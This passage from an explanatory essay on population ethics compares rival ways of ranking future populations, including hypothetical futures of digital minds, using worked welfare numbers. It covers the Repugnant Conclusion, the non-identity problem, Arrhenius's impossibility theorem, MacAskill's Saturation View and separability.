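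The drawback is that lives between zero and c make an outcome worse even though they are good for the people who live them. Future B has a value of −4,000 billion, which is far worse than an empty future. Adding 10 billion lives at level −100 would subtract only 1,050 billion. This view therefore implies that creating 10 billion people with terrible lives is much better than creating B's trillion people with lives worth living.

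Changing the critical level replaces one problem with another. At c = 5, a trillion lives at level 6 are better than future A, which is close to the Repugnant Conclusion. Raising c to 50 avoids that result, but then adding a life at 49, which may be quite good, makes the world worse. It also changes the ranking in the main example, because A ranks above C once c exceeds 40.

### Priority and equality

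On all the views so far except Sider's, it makes no difference how a fixed amount of welfare is distributed among a fixed group of people. Prioritarians, such as Nils Holtug and Matthew Adler, think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They adjust each person's welfare with a function that rises more and more slowly, and add up the results: f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ). Raising one person's welfare from 10 to 20 therefore counts for more than raising another's from 70 to 80.

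This seems humane when the population is fixed, but it makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach, because the first few points in a life count most and B's trillion lives have only those points. With the square root as f, about 90 billion people at level 1 are enough to outweigh future A, compared with more than 800 billion on the total view. Prioritarians can avoid the conclusion by using an average or a critical level, but then they also face the problems of those views.

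Egalitarians think that inequality itself makes an outcome worse. In a simple version, the value of an outcome is its total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. Larry Temkin defends the idea that inequality is bad, at least where people are worse off through no fault or choice of their own. A standard objection is that egalitarianism implies an outcome improves in one respect if the better off lose welfare and nobody gains.

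When population size varies, egalitarians must also decide how to measure inequality. For example, one population might have one person at welfare 10 and another at 20, while a larger one has one person at 10 and 999 at 20. If we add up the gaps between every pair of people, the larger population is far more unequal, at 9,990 to 10. By the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality relative to average welfare, it is far less unequal, at about 0.0005 to 0.17. If egalitarians add up the gaps, nearly every birth makes inequality worse, and it would be best for equality if nobody else were ever born. Temkin and others accept that welfare could outweigh this.

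Everyone within each of A, B and C is equal, so none of the three incurs a penalty for inequality. Arrhenius has suggested that equal relations between people might also count in an outcome's favour. If so, equality favours B, which has about 10,000 times as many pairs of equals as A.

### Suffering first

On the total view, enough happiness for some can make up for terrible suffering for others, though some people think no amount can. For example, ten billion people at level −80 and two trillion at level 1 have a total welfare of 1,200 billion, which is more than A has.

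Negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain, with less being better. Philosophers often trace it to a remark by Karl Popper that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, though he later disowned this reading. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that the view would recommend using a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Mogensen replies that animals would still suffer, so the objection works only if the weapon kills every being capable of suffering, though recommending such a weapon is no easier to accept.

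Few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, according to Mogensen, but related views still have defenders. In *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, Ajantaival (2022) argues that these views have less repugnant implications than those on which happiness can offset suffering.

A more moderate position gives suffering extra weight. After allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is correct, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. Suppose, for example, that each life in A contains 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If suffering counts four times as much, each life has a value of 50. If it counts ten times as much, the value is −10, and A is worse than a future with nobody in it.

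A suffering-focused judge therefore needs to know more than a single welfare level. If B's people have only muzak and potatoes, B contains no suffering, and a negative utilitarian would rank it above A. But a life at level 1 could also contain 100 units of happiness and 99 of suffering, and B would then be by far the worst of the three.

### Making people happy

The views so far are impersonal, since replacing one person with another who is equally well off makes no difference to the ranking. Many people reject this because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and that people who never exist don't miss out on anything. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

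Person-affecting views try to make this idea precise, but they cannot rank A, B and C from the numbers alone. If everyone in A would also exist in C, along with 10 billion others, then each person in A is 20 points better off there than in C. But if the three populations have no members in common, nobody is better or worse off in one future than in another, so these views have no basis for ranking the populations.

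How populations rank depends partly on whose welfare counts. Presentists count only people who exist now. Greaves objects that if two options differ only in whether future people live in bliss or in hell, presentism implies they are equally good. Actualists count everyone who ever actually exists, so which future is better can depend on which one comes about.

Necessitarians, including David Heyd, count only the people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. If A and C were the only options and just one person existed in both, her welfare alone would make A better, and the other 30 billion or so lives would not matter. But if B became a third option and she would not exist in it, she would stop counting, and A would no longer be better than C. It is hard to believe that adding B could change how A compares with C.

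Other theorists, including Melinda Roberts and Christopher Meacham, have explored views that minimise harm. In a simple version, the harm someone suffers in an outcome is the difference between her welfare there and the highest welfare she could have had. The best outcome is the one with the least total harm. If nobody exists in more than one outcome, nobody could have been better off, so this version too treats bliss and hell as equally good. Meacham's theory avoids this by matching people in one outcome with counterparts in another.

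### Who will be born

Different long-run policies probably produce populations with almost no members in common. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit compares two nuclear disasters. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so his choice is worse for them.

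In the other, a whole community chooses a risky energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a similar disaster. The policy also affects whom people marry and when they conceive. A child conceived a month later grows from different cells and is a different person. Parfit mentions that the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which must have changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two hundred years, he argues, there would plausibly be nobody alive who would have been born whichever policy was chosen. If the victims' lives are worth living overall, the risky policy is not worse for any of them, because they would not have existed without it.

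This is the non-identity problem. The risky policy seems clearly objectionable, but if an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the later disaster is no reason to object to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* makes the same point about climate policy, which would probably lead to different people existing in better conditions rather than make particular people better off.

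Parfit tests whether identity matters with a pair of medical programmes. One treats a condition during pregnancy, so that a child who would have been born with a disability is born without it. The other advises women with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have a different child, who does not have the disability. Each would reduce the number of children born with the disability by 1,000 a year, but there is money for only one. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes are equally worthwhile, though he says some people he knows disagree.

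Many philosophers have rejected the person-affecting idea and adopted an impersonal view, which brings back problems such as the Repugnant Conclusion. Others try to keep the idea, for example by proposing that an act can harm or wrong people without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A few accept that such choices are not wrong. This may be believable for a couple deciding whether to have a child, but it is much less believable for a policy that leads to a disaster.

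For total futures, the problem is about as severe as it could be. Any policy that determined whether A, B or C came about would affect who was conceived almost everywhere, so the three populations would soon have hardly anyone in common apart from people alive today who survived long enough.

### The procreation asymmetry

Most people who share Narveson's intuition make an exception for miserable lives. The procreation asymmetry is the view that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. It explains why a couple would have a reason not to conceive a child who would suffer terribly, but no reason to conceive a happy one. Jeff McMahan discussed the asymmetry in 1981, and Roberts and Johann Frick, among others, have since worked on it.

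Broome showed that "neither better nor worse" can't mean "equally good". If adding someone at level 5 left the outcome exactly as good as before, and so did adding the same person at level 100, the two additions would be equally good, but the second is clearly better.

Defenders therefore say that the two outcomes cannot be compared exactly, but this has odd implications. Suppose that the 10 billion people in A also exist in C, where their welfare drops from 80 to 60, and that C has 10 billion extra people at 60. In an intermediate future, the original people stay at 80 and the extra people live at 30. Neutrality implies that this future is not worse than A. C is better than the intermediate future, because it has the same people, more total welfare and perfect equality. So C is not worse than A, even though 10 billion people lose 20 points each and the only change in C's favour is the addition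 of supposedly neutral lives.

Broome calls such neutrality "greedy", because adding neutral lives can stop a bad effect from making the outcome worse, and he rejects the asymmetry partly for this reason. Frick and Wlodek Rabinowicz think it may be reasonable to accept the greediness. Mogensen shows that greediness also helps defenders of the asymmetry answer a common objection. Holtug argued that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable, since a few future people will be miserable and the happiness of the others does not count. His conclusion follows only if adding something bad and something neutral always makes an outcome worse, which defenders of the asymmetry have independent reason to deny.

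But greediness can cancel good effects too. Frick argues that humanity's survival is valuable in itself, apart from the happiness of future people. The neutral lives that survival requires might also cancel that value.

### Neutral ranges

A less sweeping position is that a life adds value if it is good enough, subtracts value if it is bad enough, and is neutral in between. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* describes views on which adding a life in this "critical range" makes the resulting outcome incommensurable with the original.

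Rabinowicz, who allows for outcomes that are on a par, can say that people may rationally use different critical levels. One outcome is then better than another only if it ranks higher at every permitted level. Broome instead treats the critical level as vague, so it is indeterminate which level in some range is correct.

If the range runs from 0 to 5, C is better than both A and B at every level. B is better than A at 0, but A is better than B at 5, so the view does not rank those two. If the range runs from 0 to 50, C is still better than B, but the view does not rank A and C either, because A is better than C at levels above 40.

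A narrow range allows more comparisons, but if the range ends at 5, a trillion lives at level 6 are still better than future A. A wide range avoids this by leaving more pairs unranked, but it also makes neutrality greedier. At the extreme, Heyd thinks that outcomes with different members are incomparable, and Ralf Bader thinks the same about outcomes with different numbers of people. On either view, none of our three futures is better than another. Greaves objects that, on either view, adding one person would not be worse even if it turned everyone else's bliss into hell.

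### What the formulas need

Nearly all these views start from a welfare level for each life. Person-affecting views also require information about who exists in each outcome, and suffering-focused views require separate figures for happiness and suffering. None of this is easy to determine even for humans, and it is much harder to place a digital life on the same scale as a human one.

Suppose A and C are human futures and B's trillion inhabitants are digital minds. On the total view, B ranks last if their welfare level is below 0.8, second if it is between 0.8 and 1.2, and first if it is above 1.2.

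A judge would also have to decide what counts as one life. The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of minds derived from scans of human brains, in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. Mogensen thinks it plausible that such copies would have lifetime welfare below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. On a critical-level view, Hanson's future would then be a catastrophe, even if every copy enjoyed its short existence.

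But the copies may not be separate people. Suppose that B's trillion lives are episodes in the lives of 10 billion people, with 100 episodes each, and that welfare adds up across episodes. The experiences are the same and the total is still 1,000 billion, but each person now has a welfare level of 100. The average therefore rises from 1 to 100, which puts B first on the average view. On the critical-level view with c at 5, the value of B rises from −4,000 billion to 950 billion, which puts it ahead of A.

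### Goods other than welfare

Each formula implies that two futures with the same people at the same welfare levels are equally good. Someone who values art, knowledge or wilderness for its own sake will disagree. A judge comparing real futures cannot hold such goods fixed, as philosophers can in their examples.

Some people value nature apart from any benefit to humans or animals. They might prefer a future that preserves species and ecosystems even if nobody is happier as a result. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Someone who agrees might object to replacing the living world with more and happier minds.

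Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as science, art and sport, and do not reduce it to welfare. Hurka thinks averaging is more plausible for excellence than for happiness. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*, although his later films had some merit. By the same reasoning, a long and comfortable future could lower the standard that earlier generations set. Hurka also understands excellence as the full development of human nature, which gives no clear way to judge the achievements of non-human minds.

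## Can any ranking avoid conclusions that most people reject?

All the views above have implications that most people would reject. This might only mean that nobody has found the right formula yet. But philosophers and economists have built on a puzzle that Parfit published in 1984 to try to prove that no formula could satisfy everything people believe about populations.

### A chain of small improvements

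Imagine a population of 1,000 people, all at a welfare level of 100. A first change raises them all to 101 and adds 1,000 people at level 1, whose lives are only just worth living. This looks like an improvement, because the original people gain and the new people have lives that are good for them. The average is now 51. A second change brings all 2,000 people to level 52. This also looks like an improvement, because it raises the average and the total and removes the inequality.

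If both judgements are correct, 2,000 people at 52 are better than 1,000 at 100. Some people may accept that, but we can make the same two changes again.

| Round | After raising and adding | Average | After levelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | 51 | 2,000 at 52 |
| 2 | 2,000 at 53 and 2,000 at 1 | 27 | 4,000 at 28 |
| 3 | 4,000 at 29 and 4,000 at 1 | 15 | 8,000 at 16 |
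| 4 | 8,000 at 17 and 8,000 at 1 | 9 | 16,000 at 10 |
| 5 | 16,000 at 11 and 16,000 at 1 | 6 | 32,000 at 7 |
| 10 | 512,000 at 5.2 and 512,000 at 1 | 3.1 | 1,024,000 at 4.1 |

With these numbers, the level approaches 4 but never falls below it. If each gain is 0.1 and the new people live at 0.1, the limit is 0.4, and smaller numbers can bring the limit as close to zero as we like. The chain therefore leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than the starting population with excellent lives.

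This is a variant of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. In Parfit's version, the extra people are added without any benefit to the others, and he claimed only that the addition does not make things worse. A Pomona College course handout (2021) illustrates his version by starting with 100 people at a quality of life of 1.0, adding 100 at 0.4, and then putting all 200 at 0.8. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) also gives the original people a small gain, which makes it harder to deny that the first change is an improvement. His argument needs only one round of adding people and equalising welfare. It starts with one million people at a welfare level of 100, raises them to 101 while adding 99 million at 1, and then puts all 100 million at 3.

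The argument relies on three principles:

- Benign Addition: an outcome is better if everyone who already exists in it gains and the only other change is that extra people have lives worth living.
- Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: if the same people exist in two outcomes, the one with more total welfare, a higher average and a more equal distribution is better.
- Transitivity: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

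Transitivity turns a series of modest comparisons into a verdict on two populations that nobody compared directly.

Most of the views in the last section reject one of the other two principles. The average view rejects the first change because it lowers the average from 100 to 51. The critical-level view with a level of 5 also rejects this change, because it lowers the value from 95,000 to 92,000. Sider's theory rejects the levelling because the theory gives better lives more weight. The total view accepts every step.

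Huemer defends Benign Addition by appealing to self-interest. Everyone who would exist in at least one of the outcomes has reason to prefer the larger population, because the original people are better off in it and the new people would rather live at level 1 than not at all. He thinks even someone who doesn't count merely possible people should agree, since the people who exist in both outcomes still gain. The argument is strong, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine a large population.

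### Arrhenius's theorem

One could respond to the paradox by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, but Arrhenius has looked for conflicts that remain even then. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he proves that no population axiology can satisfy all five of the conditions below. For each condition, the last column gives a view that violates it.

| Condition | In plain words | A view that violates it |
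|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. | Negative utilitarianism, if nobody in either population suffers |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for leaving one other person slightly worse off, however badly off she is. | Views on which relieving suffering always comes first |
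| Non-Elitism | A slight loss to one of the best off can be worth it if it lifts enough worse-off people to just below her old level. | Sider's theory |
| Weak Non-Sadism | There is some number of terrible lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with good lives, however many. | The average and critical-level views |
| Weak Quality Addition | Whoever else exists, adding some population of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones. | The total view |

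Weak Quality Addition rules out what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which most people find even harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. The Very Repugnant Conclusion says that any population of excellent lives is worse than some population that combines as many terrible lives as we like with enough barely good ones. Arrhenius notes that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving suffering extra weight. But the theorem still applies to them, so they must give up one of the other conditions.

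The proof works by repetition, like the chain above. Non-Elitism concerns a slight loss to one person. Arrhenius applies it to one person after another, and then to one welfare level after another, to show that enough gains to people at a low level can compensate for a large loss to any number of people at a high level. He applies General Non-Extreme Priority in a similar way, and the resulting conditions contradict the remaining ones. A reader can find each small trade reasonable but be unwilling to accept their combined result.

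The theorem assumes that a finite number of small steps connects any two welfare levels, which Teruji Thomas, among others, has questioned. He and Nebel revived the view that any amount of higher goods outranks any amount of simple pleasure. On this view, no finite series of small additions of pleasure turns a life without creativity into one with it. Such a view can escape the theorem, but a similar conflict may return when choices involve risk, since small changes in probability could replace small changes in welfare.

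Not everyone finds the conditions compelling either. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks it would be immoral to accept someone else's negative welfare so that people whose lives are already good can have better ones, so he doesn't see theorems that require such trades as a threat to his view. Someone who already thinks that adding barely good lives can make a world much worse also has a reason to doubt Weak Non-Sadism. But some version of Egalitarian Dominance appears in all six theorems that *Reconstructing Arrhenius* tabulates, and it's hard to see why anyone would reject it unless they cared only about suffering.

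The theorem shows that the five conditions are inconsistent, so at least one of them is false. It doesn't show which one, and it doesn't imply that no outcome is better than another. Ten billion people at 80 are still better than the same number at 60, according to the total, average and critical-level views alike. The theorem is a problem for someone who wants a complete theory that never conflicts with intuition, but much less of a problem for someone who has to compare two particular futures that every plausible theory ranks in the same order.

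### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer, like Tännsjö, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. He argues that an intuition is a good candidate for revision if it conflicts with firmer intuitions, biases could explain it, and no satisfactory theory supports it. He thinks the intuition that excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones meets all three conditions.

He suggests several biases. People may ask which world they would prefer to live in, which ignores how many others get to live. They may also have trouble recognising a life that is only slightly good. For example, someone who tries to imagine a lifetime of nothing but mild, uniform pleasure may imagine being bored, and so judge a life that is actually bad.

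Huemer also describes a couple, Jon and Mary, who are considering a third child. The child would have a good life, but Jon and Mary would be slightly worse off. A friend advises that it would be better not to have the child, which sounds reasonable. They have the child anyway, a daughter called Sally. Twenty years later, the friend says over dinner that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. This sounds outrageous, although the friend has only put his earlier judgement into the past tense. Huemer takes this contrast as a sign that people undervalue lives that have not started yet. He may be right, but the remark would be offensive even if it were true, and the family's love for Sally gives them a new reason to be glad she exists.

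### Numbers too large to trust

Broome and Huemer also distrust the intuition because it concerns numbers that nobody can picture. Evidence on scope insensitivity gives this worry some support. Huemer adds that people are bad at compounding small quantities. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it could be folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. He thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they conclude that no number of slightly good lives could be worth as much as a million excellent ones.

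The paper example shows that people are bad at estimating products by intuition, but it doesn't show that the value of a population is a product, which is the point in dispute.

The intuition may not depend on large numbers at all. The philosopher Theron Pummer has considered whether enough very mild pains, each felt by a different person, could be worse than two years of torture for one person. He argues that the answer "no" has reasonable intuitive support that doesn't require grasping a very large number. In a similar case with small numbers, one life at welfare level 100 has less total welfare than thirty lives at level 4, and thirty is easy to imagine. If someone still thinks the single life is better, trouble imagining billions doesn't explain her judgement, although she might be misjudging what a life at level 4 is like.

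Debunking therefore seems to weaken the case against the Repugnant Conclusion without removing it. It works best against someone who relies entirely on her reaction to an enormous, dreary population, and least well against someone who already favours average welfare in small cases.

### What 29 authors agreed on

In 2021, Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others, published a joint statement on how much weight the Repugnant Conclusion should have. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that other properties of a theory matter and may be decisive. They also agree that the conflict between the conclusion and plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.

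The statement's signatories do not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. They disagree about why their shared claims are true. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion, and others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for it. Some doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning until we have settled how to rank populations.

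They also argue that rival theories have repugnant implications too, once we include people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose that a trillion beings live at level −10 whatever we do. Adding 10 billion people at 80 would raise the average to about −9.1, while adding a trillion people at 1 would raise it to −4.5. On the average view, adding the trillion barely good lives is therefore better. If every serious theory has some implication of this kind, having one counts less against the total view.

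Some signatories also point out that the conclusion requires populations of unlimited size, which may never be possible. Theories that disagree about such cases might agree about all the options people actually have. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises this possibility for climate policy, where all theories of value may favour the same response. That possibility is less reassuring for a future of digital minds, where the much larger population could be a real option.

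The statement also cites a late paper in which Parfit called his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a "mistake", saying that people can't reject strong arguments merely because the conclusions seem implausible. Zuber and colleagues concede that he might never have agreed with their three claims.

### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels accept that each step in a chain of outcomes can be an improvement but deny that the last must be better than the first. Rachels asks us to compare fifty years of ecstasy with a slightly less intense pleasure that lasts much longer. The longer pleasure seems better. If we repeat the trade often enough, we reach an extremely long period of very mild pleasure, which he thinks is worse than the fifty years of ecstasy.

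Huemer doesn't share that intuition, and he suspects it comes from difficulty grasping long periods. When he shortens the ecstasy to one second, a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better to him. He also offers two arguments for transitivity.

The first is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She has A, and pays a little to swap it for C. She then pays to swap C for B, and B for A, so she ends up with A again but less money. Critics such as Robert Nozick have questioned whether choosing the better of two options is always rational, so this argument may show only that a person with cyclical values should not act on each comparison separately.

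The second argument concerns value directly. Suppose that A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A, and that the four are unrelated. Having A and C should be better than having B and D, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But having B and D should also be better than having A and C, because B is better than C and D is better than A. Each pair would then be better than the other, which is absurd. To avoid this conclusion, Temkin and Rachels would have to deny that a combination of unrelated things becomes better when each is replaced by something better.

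Cycles would also make it much harder to judge total futures. If each population in our chain is better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last, then every population in the chain is worse than some other. A judge could therefore compare every pair correctly and still have no best future to recommend.

### Leaving gaps

In his last papers, Parfit explored the less drastic possibility that populations of different sizes are only imprecisely comparable, which would leave the ranking incomplete. Each population in a series could then be no worse than the one before it, even though the last was clearly worse than the first.

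Appealing to imprecision works best against Parfit's original version of the paradox, where the first change need only make things no worse. In the version with 1,000 people, anyone who appeals to imprecision must also deny that the first change is an improvement, although everyone in the original population gains. A critical range from 0 to 50 has this result. The first change makes things better if the critical level is 0 and worse if it is 5, so the view leaves the two populations unranked.

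The same range also leaves the first population unranked against the million lives at 4.1. It therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but most people reject that conclusion because they believe the million lives are worse, and the range doesn't support that belief.

Leaving some populations unranked doesn't escape Arrhenius's theorem either. He does not assume that every two populations are comparable, and his conditions require one option to be at least as good as another, so leaving them unranked violates a condition. Someone might still think this is a milder violation than ranking them the wrong way round. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019), which uses such theorems to argue against giving AI systems a single precise objective, proves that at least two pairs in the cycle must be unranked. If only one were, transitivity would rank it through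 the other steps.

### Valuing variety

Parfit's own response in the 1980s, which he called perfectionism, was that losing one of the best things in life makes an outcome worse even if people gain a great deal overall. On this view, levelling is wrong once the world loses something like Mozart's music. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to Enya. It is hard to see why losing Mozart in particular should outweigh any gain in other goods.

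Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft MacAskill wrote based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, puts a related idea in mathematical form. MacAskill starts from what he calls the monoculture problem. In a world called Variety, a vast number of people have excellent and very different lives. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better.

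Most axiologies instead imply that Homogeneity is better than Variety. If everyone in Variety were raised to the level of its best life, the result would be better, because many people would gain and nobody would lose. The result would also have the same number of people at each welfare level as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good on any view based only on welfare levels. With digital minds, a civilisation could act on this ranking by finding the mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of resources and copying it as many times as possible.

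MacAskill offers several reasons to value variety for its own sake. Most people, given an extraordinarily long life, would not choose to repeat their single best moment forever. The first creation of Michelangelo's *David* seems to matter more than the thousandth replica. And he would regard it as a tremendous loss if a slightly less wonderful kind of joy never occurred because all the resources had gone to the best kind.

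### How saturation works

The Saturation View arranges all possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. An experience's type covers its qualitative character, such as whether it involves awe or affection, but not how good it is. Each good experience adds intensity, in proportion to its welfare, to its own place in the landscape and to nearby places. A saturation function converts the intensity at each place into value. It rises more and more slowly and never passes a fixed limit, so near-duplicates add less and less value. Bad experiences go through the same process separately, and a world's value is the total from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

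MacAskill illustrates this with a landscape of cells in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types of experience whose welfare is at least 0.01 above or below zero, and the central cell is for those closer to zero. An experience of an outer type spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally, while one of the central type affects only its own cell. An intensity of x gives a cell a value of x/(x + 1), which is 0.5 when x is 1, 0.75 when x is 3, and always below 1.

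An experience at level 6 whose type is in the middle of the top row reaches six cells and adds an intensity of 1 to each, so it is worth 6 × 0.5 = 3. The table shows what happens in some larger worlds.

| World | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One experience at 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two at 6, same type | 12 | 4 |
| Two at 6, types on opposite sides of the grid | 12 | 5 |
| Monoculture of one side type | 6,000 | 5.99 |
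| All eight outer types equally | 600 | 8.85 |
| Any number of experiences between 0 and 0.01 | no limit | below 1 |

A monoculture always scores below 6 because no type reaches more than six cells, while a varied world can approach 9. In the table, the varied world ranks higher with a tenth of the monoculture's welfare.

The last row blocks the Mere Addition Paradox. MacAskill begins with a huge population at level 10, spread over all eight outer types, whose value is already very close to 9. He then makes everyone slightly better off and adds an even larger population at 0.001, which increases the value a little more. So far, the Saturation View is consistent with Benign Addition. The next step would level everyone's welfare to barely above zero. But the outer types don't exist at that level, so everyone would have to move to the central cell, and the world's value would drop below 1. Levelling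 is still an improvement when it leaves everyone's type unchanged. MacAskill thinks people accepted the general principle because they weren't thinking about variety.

The toy model blocks the chain rather late. A large enough population of all eight outer types at level 0.01 can have a value as close to 9 as we like, so it can be better than any particular population at level 100. Anyone who thinks a life at level 0.01 is barely worth living will say that the Repugnant Conclusion has returned. The full theory has more room to avoid this because better experiences can reach further across the landscape than worse ones, but much then depends on how quickly their reach grows.

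The view must also violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions, and MacAskill acknowledges that it violates General Non-Extreme Priority. When a world is close to the maximum, even a very large benefit adds almost nothing, so no fixed benefit can always make up for a small harm to someone else. He thinks it is enough to satisfy a weaker version of the condition that applies only where there is still room for improvement.

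### Boredom, confinement and cheap suffering

Some readers doubted the starting intuition that a monotonous world is worse than a varied one. Paolo Lammens, commenting on the forum post in which MacAskill (2026) introduced *The Saturation View*, argued that this intuition counts boredom twice. A monotonous world sounds worse because we imagine being bored in it, he said, but the welfare levels already include any boredom. If they are truly as high as in the varied world, there is nothing left to object to. In his draft, MacAskill tries to rule this out by supposing that the repeated moment never becomes boring. Lammens replied that nobody can really imagine this, because nothing in human experience is like it.

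In his response to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill grants that people who don't share the intuition will probably not find the theory persuasive. He again asks them whether they would want variety within their own lives. If the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental, as many utilitarians think, the same preference should apply across lives. This argument helps only if the preference within a life isn't a result of boredom, so the disagreement with Lammens remains. It seems reasonable to treat the intuition as weak evidence, about as reliable as the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion.

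Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that anyone who values something other than welfare, such as wilderness for its own sake, must also sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for some people and better for none. This is a fair reply, but it means the view gives up one of the main attractions of the total view.

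Lammens also criticised the assumption that barely good experiences occupy only a small part of the landscape. He called it ad hoc and asked why such experiences couldn't be more varied than excellent ones. The Forethought draft gives two answers. The first is that the landscape represents only variety worth having, and our judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant shows that dull lives contain little of it. This fits the theory to the intuition, so the theory can't then independently support that intuition. The second, more substantial answer is that some types of experience, such as creative insight, may not exist in a barely good form, while few if any types seem to exist only in that form.

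The second answer applies to experiences better than to whole lives. A life can contain great joy and great suffering that almost cancel out, so lives barely worth living can include nearly every type of experience. If the theory adds up experiences, a large enough population of such "rollercoaster" lives can be better than a population of excellent ones. MacAskill doesn't find this repugnant and says he is commissioning research on whether other people do. If the theory adds up lives, it would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary lives, which he considers a major reason to add up experiences instead.

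The most serious objection, which MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem, is that the badness of suffering saturates too. Suppose the nine-cell world contains nothing but sixty experiences at level −100, all of one type in the middle of a side. Adding six more of the same kind would lower its value by only about 0.0005, while adding one experience at level 0.009 would raise it by about 0.009, so adding all seven would make the world better. Tobias Häberli, another commenter, pointed out that torture is no less bad for the victim when others have already suffered something similar.

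MacAskill thinks this is the strongest argument against his view, and he considers limiting the total value of happiness but not the total badness of suffering. But then enough barely bad lives could outweigh any amount of bliss, and a tiny chance of enough suffering could determine every decision. He also argues that anyone who sets a limit on how bad things can get and maximises expected value will face similar problems. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the universe is empty and a 50% chance that it already contains enormous suffering. Such a person could accept a plan that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion suffering lives in the second.

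He proposes making saturation extremely slow, so that added suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. He thinks our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable. Häberli replied that the Repugnant Conclusion also involves astronomical numbers, so if that case counts against the total view, this one should count against the Saturation View. Häberli's reply seems right. And if digital minds are easy to copy, astronomical numbers of near-copies may come to exist.

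Slow saturation also keeps the Saturation View's rankings closer to the total view's in more ordinary comparisons. MacAskill suggests, as an example, that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get halfway to the limit for one type. Ten trillion near-identical digital minds that each last a week are far fewer than that, so the Saturation View would rank them above 10 billion long-lived humans, as the total view does. With a much lower limit, it would rank the human future higher, and the draft does not determine which limit is right.

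## When does comparing the affected part settle the whole?

Every choice leaves some lives unchanged, including those of people who have already died and of any beings in galaxies too distant to reach. A judge who could leave these lives out of the comparison would have much less to grasp. Some axiologies allow this, but others, including the average view, do not.

### Crossing out the unaffected

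Let X and Y be the groups of beings that two options would add to the world, and let Z be the background population, which exists either way. The complete outcomes are then X + Z and Y + Z. An axiology is separable if the following holds for every X, Y and Z:

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

The total view and the critical-level view are both separable because, under each, Z adds the same amount to both sums. A judge who accepts either view can compare only X with Y, without knowing how many beings Z contains, what kind they are, or whether their lives are good.

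*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines the background by how many lives there are at each welfare level, not by who lives them. If every available policy leads to at least a billion lives at level 40 over the next century, a billion such lives are background, even if each policy would cause different people to be born. This makes sense only on impersonal views, but on those views the non-identity problem doesn't put every future person in the affected part.

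The best-known argument for separability is an objection to the average view. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be good. On the average view, the child makes the world better only if her welfare is above the average for everyone who ever lives. That average depends partly on how people lived in ancient Egypt, so the couple would have a reason to study Egyptology before deciding. But facts about ancient Egypt seem irrelevant to whether the child's life would be a good addition, however easy they are to discover. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) traces the objection to a 1981 paper by Jeff McMahan and the Egyptian example to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

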